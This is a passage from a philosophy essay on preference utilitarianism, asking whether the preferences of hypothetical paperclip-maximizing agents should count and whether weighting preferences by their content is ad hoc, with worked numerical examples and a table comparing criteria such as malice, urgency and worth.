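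One participant appeals to a weighted mixture of moral theories, which we might use because we are unsure which theory is right or because our intuitions conflict. The machine could do reasonably well by several of these theories. Its desires can be satisfied, it can learn and grow, and it may achieve remarkable things in science and engineering. It might even feel pleasure, depending on how its mind works. The participant concludes that its existence is better than nothing, but far worse than the best use of the same resources.

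Suppose we give 40 per cent weight to theories on which the machine's existence is worth 10, and 60 per cent weight to theories on which it is worth −5. The weighted average is 4 − 3 = 1, so we should keep the machine. But this assumes that a unit of value is the same size in each theory, which is at least as hard to establish as a common unit for different people's preferences.

Another participant replies that desires can also go unsatisfied. Even if the machine turned everything within reach into paperclips, it might also want to convert parts of the multiverse that it can't reach. If frustrated desires count against the machine's existence, that existence could be worse than nothing even on the theories that seemed to favour it. In the table, an agent that gets a thousandth of what it wants still adds something on the content-neutral sum, but it is a heavy loss with a half charge for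 frustrated desires.

Others object to the AI's life itself. One participant finds an AI obsessed with paperclips about as repugnant as a cow that wants to be eaten, and thinks the AI's life isn't worth living. Asked whether the AI would be wrong to disagree, the participant says they are judging by their own standards. This judgement is about the content of the AI's preferences, and it is open to the familiar objection that the judge's tastes are deciding the matter.

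Another reason to let the machine die, which tempts one participant, is that if a single machine has any positive value, somebody will argue that enough of them are worth more than a small number of humans. That argument is sound on a theory that simply adds up value.

A preference utilitarian can give a paperclip world some value without thinking it is nearly as good as ours. A world run by one paperclip agent may contain very few minds, since simple machinery can do most of the work. If the agent needs smarter workers, it might build them with other preferences that it never satisfies. Distant beings who care what happens here may also want something quite different from a paperclip world.

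Suppose one agent wants paperclips with strength 1,000,000 and gets 90 per cent of what it wants, which adds 900,000 to total preference satisfaction. If the same resources could support ten billion people with preferences of total strength 100 each, satisfied to degree 0.8, they would add 800 billion. So a preference utilitarian can strongly prefer the world with people in it without discounting the preference for paperclips.

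On the satisfaction reading, though, people have no special advantage either. A hundred billion small, undemanding minds that want the Moon to stay in orbit might use fewer resources than ten billion people, and they would all get what they want. If each had a preference of strength 100, together they would contribute 10,000 billion to the total.

### When a preference arises

It might be enough to treat preferences that don't exist yet differently from those that do. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends this approach with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A happy man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon them all and want only to read about science, but he would be more satisfied overall. If we simply add up satisfaction, we should give him the pill, even by force. According to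 the essay, this would not be better for him if he doesn't want it. The preferences that would make him glad he took the pill won't exist unless he takes it.

On what the essay calls preference-affecting views, satisfying preferences is good, but creating satisfied ones has no value in itself. One version counts only the preferences that will exist whatever we choose. Suppose the man's present preferences would be satisfied to a total of 500 without the pill and not at all with it, while his new ones would be satisfied to a total of 800. The score is then 500 without the pill and 0 with it, because the new preferences don't count.

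Under this rule, we also get no credit for preferences about the Moon, Parfit's drug or Fehige's tree, or for building agents who want a paperclip factory. We don't have to decide whether any of these things is worth wanting, and the rule applies equally to a pill that made someone love Mozart. So we don't need a rule about content to block manufactured preferences.

But the simple version goes too far. If we create someone and then torture her, her preference that we stop exists only because we created her, so the rule ignores it when we decide whether to create her. The obvious fix is to count the frustration of new preferences but not their satisfaction. This is antifrustrationism for everyone who doesn't exist yet, and it implies that an empty future is better than a nearly perfect one, if we leave aside what existing people want for the future. According to the essay, preference-affecting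 views will probably give relatively less priority to preventing extinction.

It also mentions a compromise in which new satisfied preferences count to some extent, but rejects it because it would still impose too much on others. The compromise wouldn't reliably stop people from manufacturing preferences either, because if new preferences counted for a tenth as much as existing ones, we could make ten times as many.

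A rule about timing also doesn't tell us what to do once the agents exist. Suppose somebody ignores the rule and builds the extra 100,001 agents who want the factory. They are now as real as the other 900,000, and together they outweigh the person facing torture. We could refuse to count them because of how they came about, but that is hardly their fault. If parents had a daughter only to gain an extra vote for the family, we wouldn't take away her vote. The rule gives us a reason to stop people from building such agents, but once they exist, we need a discount, a cap or some other limit on what their preferences can outweigh to protect the victim.

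A rule about when preferences arise doesn't help either, if we are going to create somebody and have to choose whom. Suppose we can create either a million beings who want friends and music or a million who each want a thousand paperclips. Both groups would get everything they wanted, with equally strong preferences and equally rich feelings. Both sets of preferences would be new, so the rule treats them alike. Anyone who thinks we should create the first group is giving weight to what preferences are about.

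## Is content weighting ad hoc?

Suppose someone becomes a preference utilitarian because she wants to respond to what others want rather than impose her will on them. Then she hears about the sadists who want somebody to suffer in the desert, and decides that their preferences don't count. The sadists may object that they are among the others she meant to respond to. By excluding them, she seems to be imposing her own will after all. The paperclip agents could make the same objection with more justification, since they don't want to hurt anyone.

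Critics who call content weighting ad hoc may be making any of three complaints about the person who does the weighting:

1. She picked the weights to get the verdict she already wanted.
2. She has no good reason to draw the line between favoured and disfavoured contents where she does.
3. Her weights are her own preferences in disguise.

These complaints don't always go together. If an official picks her weights by rolling dice, they are completely arbitrary, but she isn't aiming at a verdict or indulging her tastes. A devout official might give extra weight to whatever her scriptures praise, even when she dislikes the result. People outside her religion will still say that she is imposing its values on them.

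### Picking weights to get a verdict

We can always find a factor that gives the verdict we want. In the world with 9.999 billion paperclip agents, a factor of about 0.0001 protected one person from torture, and we found that number by working backwards from that verdict.

Suppose we keep choosing factors this way. We judge that medicine should come before stamps in some case, so we give stamps a factor of 0.3. To match our judgement about domino towers, we give them 0.05. These factors produce the verdicts we want because we chose each one to fit. But we can't use them to work out what to do about a population that wants more beer mats, because we would have to decide on the verdict before we could choose the factor.

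### Drawing the line

A village that sets its speed limit at 30 could just as well have chosen 31, but few people mind, because speed is related to danger. They would mind a limit that applied only to red cars, because a car's color has no bearing on how dangerous it is.

It doesn't matter much whether we multiply preferences for paperclips by 0.1 or 0.12, but it does matter whether paperclips differ in some relevant way from the things we count in full. A stamp collector, for example, fills his house with stamps he will never stick on a letter. If we count his preference in full and his neighbour's preference for paperclips at a tenth, we owe her an explanation, and it can't just be that more people collect stamps.

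### Preferences in disguise

Suppose a thousand agents each want paperclips with strength 1, and an official multiplies their preferences by 0.1. Their total falls from 1,000 to 100. She would get the same result by counting them in full and then adding a preference of her own against paperclips, with strength 900. If there were a million agents, her preference would need a strength of 900,000. In general, applying a factor *f* to *n* agents who each want something with strength *s* has the same effect as adding an opposing preference of strength

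(1 − *f*) × *n* × *s*.

Nobody's preference grows stronger every time another person disagrees with it, so the official has far more influence than she would have if she counted her dislike as one preference among others, as Hare required.

This doesn't prove that her factor expresses a dislike. A referee who disallows a goal changes the score as much as the player who scored it, but if she is applying a proper rule, we don't accuse her of playing for the other side. Whether the official is more like a referee or a player depends on what kind of rule she is applying.

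### What a good criterion would look like

We can ask three things of a criterion for discounting preferences:

- Can we state it without mentioning paperclips?
- Does it give acceptable verdicts on cases that nobody had in mind when designing it?
- Does it do so without further exceptions?

A rule for discounting preferences can be ad hoc even if it doesn't mention paperclips. Suppose we discount every preference about metal objects less than five centimetres long. We would then have to discount a widow's wish that her husband's wedding ring stay with him in his grave. If we make an exception for jewellery, the same problem arises for medals and keys.

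A criterion that does well on all three questions is unlikely to have been designed to produce one verdict, and it probably reflects a real difference between preferences. It could still reflect the values of whoever adopted it. The devout official's rule, for example, might do well, at least as judged by people who share her religion.

### Moral and non-moral aims

Perhaps we can distinguish a moral preference from others by whether its holder cares about the outcome even when she won't perceive it. When I want my dinner to taste good, I care only about how it tastes to me. But when I want other people not to suffer, I care about whether they really suffer, so deceiving me about it wouldn't help.

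This would make the paperclip agent a moralist, because it wants paperclips to exist whether or not it sees them. To exclude it, we could add that moral preferences are about people's well-being or what sorts of people there should be, and that they are usually fair and impartial in at least some ways. The paperclip agent's preference has none of these features. We could then count people's preferences about their own experiences as usual, and discount preferences about the rest of the world unless they are moral.

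The paperclip agent might say that we have described human morality and called it morality in general. It could write its own list, on which moral preferences are usually about paperclips. A test that doesn't depend on subject matter, such as how people treat one another's moral preferences, may not separate our morality from the agent's either. Few of us disapprove of someone for preferring vanilla to chocolate, but we disapprove of cruelty, and often of people who tolerate it. A paperclip agent has reason to do the same, because it would get more paperclips by rewarding those who make them and punishing both those who don't and those who fail to punish.

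The list also gives poor results for many human preferences. Parents make sacrifices for their children even when they will never learn whether the sacrifice helped. Their preference isn't about their own experiences, but it is hardly impartial, since they would be wrong to sacrifice a stranger's happiness as freely as their own. Similarly, if there were two lifeless universes that nobody would ever visit, one containing a printed record of every possible chess game and the other the same record with a few games missing, somebody who doesn't like chess might still strongly prefer the complete record. His preference isn't about anyone's well-being, and neither is a conservationist's wish to leave a barren valley alone. If we discount the paperclip agent's preference for this reason, we have to discount theirs too.

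Some preferences that have most of the marks of a moral preference are worse than a wish for paperclips. A man who wants all women to wear veils has a view about how people should live, and he may apply it to every woman alike. Dworkin's Nazi has views about what sorts of people there should be. To get acceptable verdicts, we would have to count only *good* moral preferences, which would again require us to judge what is good.

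### Stamps, monuments and an empty valley

The criteria based on malice, self-regard, urgency and worth can all be stated without mentioning paperclips. Stamp collectors, monument builders and conservationists are useful further tests, because most people would give their interests some consideration even without sharing them.

Excluding malice doesn't affect any of the three preferences. The exclusion may need an exception for a torture victim who wants her torturer in prison, and perhaps another for cases where everyone affected wants the same thing, like the brothers who would each give up a finger to see the other lose one. Chang can handle the second kind of case without an ad hoc exception. He thinks that satisfying racist or malicious preferences shouldn't count towards social welfare, but he applies principles of fairness only when someone they protect is willing to invoke them. Neither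 brother would invoke them, so the exchange could go ahead.

This resembles the rule that followed everyone's wishes when they agreed and used weights when they didn't, which ranked food and paperclips in a circle. Chang holds that his proposals avoid circles and still rank every option. They break some conditions that social choice theorists sometimes impose, but he considers those conditions too strict. His solution would make excluding malice less ad hoc, but it doesn't affect harmless paperclip agents, whose preferences this criterion counts in full.

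Counting only preferences about the holder's own life works well for the collector who wants stamps in his albums and for the man who wants to build a monument, but it gives no weight to the conservationist's preference. If we make an exception for her, we need another criterion to explain why an empty valley deserves one and a moon covered in paperclips doesn't.

Urgency puts all three projects in the same class as paperclips, because nobody will be in pain, incapacitated or dead without them. Suppose we multiply the strength of all such preferences by 0.1. A thousand people want a concert hall with strength 10 each, and 150 people want treatment for toothache with the same strength. The hall scores 1,000 and the treatment 1,500, so we should treat the toothaches. Anyone who thinks this undervalues music can raise the factor to 0.2, so that the hall wins by 2,000 to 1,500, but must then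 raise it for paperclips too. Because the criterion doesn't allow separate adjustments for music and paperclips, it is much less open to the complaint that its weights were picked to get a verdict.

Judging whether a thing is worth wanting gives a good answer to the neighbour who asked about stamps. A collector can tell us about the engraving on his stamps and the vanished countries that issued them. Someone who just wants as many stamps as possible to exist, no matter where, has nothing like this to tell us, so we can treat him as we treat the paperclip agent. A woman who collects early paperclips because she admires their design would count along with the stamp collector, so judging worth this way isn't a prejudice against paperclips.

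Monuments and valleys are harder cases. A believer thinks her god deserves a monument, while an atheist thinks there is no god to honour. A conservationist sees a valley that people have wisely left alone, while a developer sees a source of gravel. In each case, both people can sincerely apply the same criterion and reach different answers, and the criterion can't settle their disagreement.

| Criterion | Stamps, a monument and an empty valley | Exceptions it seems to need | Does it discount paperclips on an empty moon? |
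|---|---|---|---|
| Marks of a moral preference | Discounts at least the valley | Parents' love, and oppressive moral codes | Yes |
| No malice | Counts all three | Deserved punishment | No |
| Own life only | Counts stamps and the monument, ignores the valley | Conservation | Yes |
| Urgency | Discounts all three equally | Few | Yes, but no more than a memorial |
| Worth | Depends on who is judging | Few in the rule itself, many in any list of worthwhile things | Yes, if people like us are judging |

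Excluding malice and prioritizing urgent needs are the least ad hoc of these criteria, but neither gives us a reason to send the steel to the mourners when the paperclip agents want it just as much. Judging worth does, but it is also the criterion most open to the complaint that the weigher is deciding by their own preferences. Defenders have several replies to this complaint.

### If some things really are worth wanting

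If there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone wants, then a person who discounts preferences for paperclips may be responding to those facts rather than expressing a taste. Similarly, a teacher who marks a sum as wrong is applying arithmetic rather than imposing her will on the pupil, and she would have to give the same mark even if she wished the answer were different.

This reply would answer the complaint about disguise if we knew the facts. But the teacher can show her pupil the mistake by going through the sum, and we have no comparable way to show a paperclip agent its mistake. It could reflect forever and still want paperclips. People who believe in objective value also disagree about what is valuable, and each side can call the other's weights prejudice.

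Facts about value might not favour content weighting. Perhaps objective value consists in agents getting what they want, whatever that is. So if there are facts about value, some set of weights could be correct, but that wouldn't show that ours is.

### Judgements about cases as evidence

Someone who picks weights to match her moral judgements may reply that people test any moral theory against such judgements. If a theory implies that we should torture someone to please distant sadists, that is a reason to doubt the theory. It would be odd to ignore that reason just because we thought the torture was wrong before we added up the preferences.

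Chang describes an example of Amartya Sen's in which a government can help a poor person at a rich person's expense. It can either transfer some wealth or let the poor person, who would greatly enjoy it, torture the rich one. Suppose the rich person starts with a utility of 10 and the poor one with 2, and that either policy would leave each with 7, raising the total from 12 to 14. A theory that looks only at how much utility each person has must treat the two policies as equally good. Most people are sure that they aren't, and that judgement is evidence that it matters where the utility comes from.

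The torture judgement is about as good as moral evidence gets. Most of us understand what torture is, have no stake in the case, and would judge it the same way tomorrow. Judgements about paperclip agents are less reliable, because nobody has met one and our low opinion of their aim may just reflect how hard it is to imagine wanting paperclips as much as we want our friends to recover.

Our judgements also rarely give exact weights. We may be sure that a preference for paperclips should count for less than an equally strong wish to escape pain, but have no view about whether its relative weight should be 0.1 or 0.001.

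Still, fitting one weight to many judgements is less ad hoc than giving each judgement its own weight. If a single weight for all non-urgent preferences gave acceptable verdicts about stamps, monuments, tennis balls and paperclips, we would have some reason to trust it on beer mats. That would be a fair answer to the complaint about picking weights to get a verdict, but a weaker answer to the complaint about disguise, because we would still be fitting the weight to our own judgements.

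### Choices that the content-neutral view has to make

A defender of content weighting can also point out that any way of totalling preferences involves contestable choices. The content-neutral view leaves open whose preferences to add. Tomasik notes that if we ignored differences in brain capacity, plants and bacteria might dominate the sum. If we require consciousness, we have to decide what counts as consciousness. Carlsmith imagines aliens who examine how our minds work and conclude that we aren't "schmonscious", because we lack the exact arrangement that matters to them. We would probably feel that they had excluded us for a parochial reason.

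The choice of whom to include can decide a dispute by itself. Tomasik thinks many wild animals suffer so much that less wilderness may be better. Suppose 1,000 conservationists want a forest to stay wild, with strength 10, and 500 people want the opposite just as strongly. The conservationists win by 10,000 to 5,000. Now suppose we also count a million animals that the forest's predators and parasites will eat alive, each with a preference of strength 1 that counts against the wilderness. The conservationists lose by 1,005,000 to 10,000. Tomasik expects them to object that this way of settling the dispute favours his side. They might add that nature itself has a very strong preference to be left in peace.

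We also have to put everyone's preferences on one scale, which is hard for some preferences. A man may say that he wouldn't accept one second of torture even in return for eternal bliss. If we take him literally, his preference against torture is infinitely strong and could outweigh everybody else's preferences. Tomasik would probably treat it as extremely strong but finite. That seems sensible, but it overrules what the man says about how much he cares.

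Imagining that we might turn out to be anyone doesn't remove these choices. We still have to decide how likely we are to become each individual, and to compare being one person in one situation with being another in a different situation. Greaves and Lederman call these *extended preferences*, because they are about situations that include an agent's own preferences. One judge might dread being Ana without a boiler much more than being Bela without her statue, while another might dread the two equally. It isn't obvious why rational judges should agree. If they don't, they will give Ana and Bela different weights and reach different sums.

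All this shows that the content-neutral view also depends on choices that the facts don't settle. But someone who weights preferences by content has to make all the same choices about who counts and on what scale, and then choose the weights as well. If those weights are arbitrary, they aren't justified by the fact that the content-neutral view involves arbitrary choices too. Tomasik calls the preference view "less arbitrary" than hedonism, and a defender of the content-neutral view could say the same of it compared with content weighting.

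The comparison is more useful against people who reject content weighting because it requires the weigher to make *any* judgement. By that standard, they would have to give up adding preferences altogether. They could reply that judging who has preferences is better than judging which preferences are worth satisfying. That may be right, but they would have to argue for it.

### Apple trees

Another reply is to admit that the weights are our own and say that this is nothing to be ashamed of. Suppose Johnny Appleseed, who planted apple trees across the country in American folklore, offers them to every farmer he meets. Some farmers would rather have cherry trees. Johnny doesn't claim that apple orchards are objectively better. He likes apples, has a lot of apple seeds, and hopes other people will enjoy them.

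An altruist might help people in the same spirit. She has an idea of what makes a life go well, which includes food, friendship, knowledge and freedom from pain, and she offers these to anyone who wants them. She doesn't claim that her idea is objectively correct. If she meets a paperclip agent that has no use for any of these goods, she will spend most of her time helping others, though she may occasionally help it make a paperclip.

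Like other kinds of content weighting, this is impartial between people, though it doesn't help everyone equally by their own standards. She also may not force her idea of a good life on people who refuse it, just as Johnny doesn't plant trees on farms whose owners have told him to go away. Some hedonists reject this limit. They think that, side effects aside, they ought to push people into a machine that would give them endless pleasure, even if the people begged them not to.

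Ignoring what preferences are about is less selfless than it sounds. Suppose a machine on the far side of the universe keeps producing agents with randomly chosen preferences about how matter should be arranged. You will never meet them, and they will never find out what you do. Devoting your life to giving them what they want would mean rearranging matter to suit the output of a random process. It is hard to see why this would be better than admitting that you care about some things more than others.

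If altruism is partly a project of our own, curing diseases may start to seem little different from collecting stamps, since each is something a person happens to care about. One difference is that many people want cures and are grateful for them. Another is that someone who cures diseases cares about other people's lives, even if she never hears how they turn out. But the paperclip agent also cares about the world beyond its own mind, so caring about things you will never see can't be what sets altruism apart.

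This reply answers the complaint about disguise by openly admitting that the weights reflect the preferences of the person who sets them. It works best for someone giving away their own property, as Johnny does with his seeds. If he were a minister spending everyone's taxes on apple trees, the cherry growers could fairly ask why his fondness for apples should decide how their money is spent.

### When the majority holds the scales

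Moral aggregation usually divides things that belong to no single person, so we have to worry about who sets the weights. Political liberals have reason to want some limit on which preferences count, because a content-neutral sum may favour persecuting a small minority if enough people are prejudiced against it. Refusing to count the prejudice would protect the minority.

But content weighting can also harm a minority, which the content-neutral view may protect better. Suppose a town of 1,000 people can fund either a place to play noise music or more parking spaces. A hundred residents want the music venue, each with strength 10, and the other 900 want the parking, each with strength 1. On the content-neutral view, the noise musicians win by 1,000 to 900. Now suppose the majority regards noise music as worthless and gives it half weight. The musicians' total falls to 500, and the town gets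 the parking spaces. Any factor below 0.9 would have the same effect.

The majority may be sincere. People have sincerely thought that other people's religions, love affairs and pastimes had no value, and would have said so even on reflection. This is a reason to be wary of anyone who defends giving a preference low weight by appealing to what nearly everybody thinks. If 99.99 per cent of agents wanted paperclips, nearly everybody would think that music had no value.

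Carlsmith would limit the danger by giving people a space of their own, in which nobody else's opinion of their pursuits matters. He mentions a man who watches bad television while drunk, a man who has sex with other men, and a Mormon. He uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish to change what such people do with their own time and property. With enough space of this kind, noise musicians can at least play in their garages, and we need weights only for what falls outside it.

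Somebody still has to decide where each person's space ends. Carlsmith grants that liberalism isn't fully neutral. Liberalism lets a sadist fill his back garden with paperclips but doesn't let him use it as a torture chamber. Many people will find this difference easy to justify, because torture violates the victim's space and paperclips in a garden violate nobody's. But the same principle gives little guidance about a shared shipment of steel.

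Carlsmith also gives a reason not to discount other agents merely because their values differ from ours. He discusses Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful machine should carry out what humanity would want after reflection. He asks why only humans should have a say if other intelligent beings with different values already share the world with us. If we excluded those beings because including them would make the future worse by our standards, we could exclude many humans for the same reason. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would have the people who built the machine listen only to themselves.

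A weigher can check for this by imagining that someone with very different tastes has her power and uses her criterion. The noise musicians could accept a rule that puts relieving toothache before concerts, because they get toothache too. They could accept a rule against malice, because others may one day hate them. A rule that favours worthwhile pursuits is much riskier for them if the people who want the parking spaces decide what is worthwhile.
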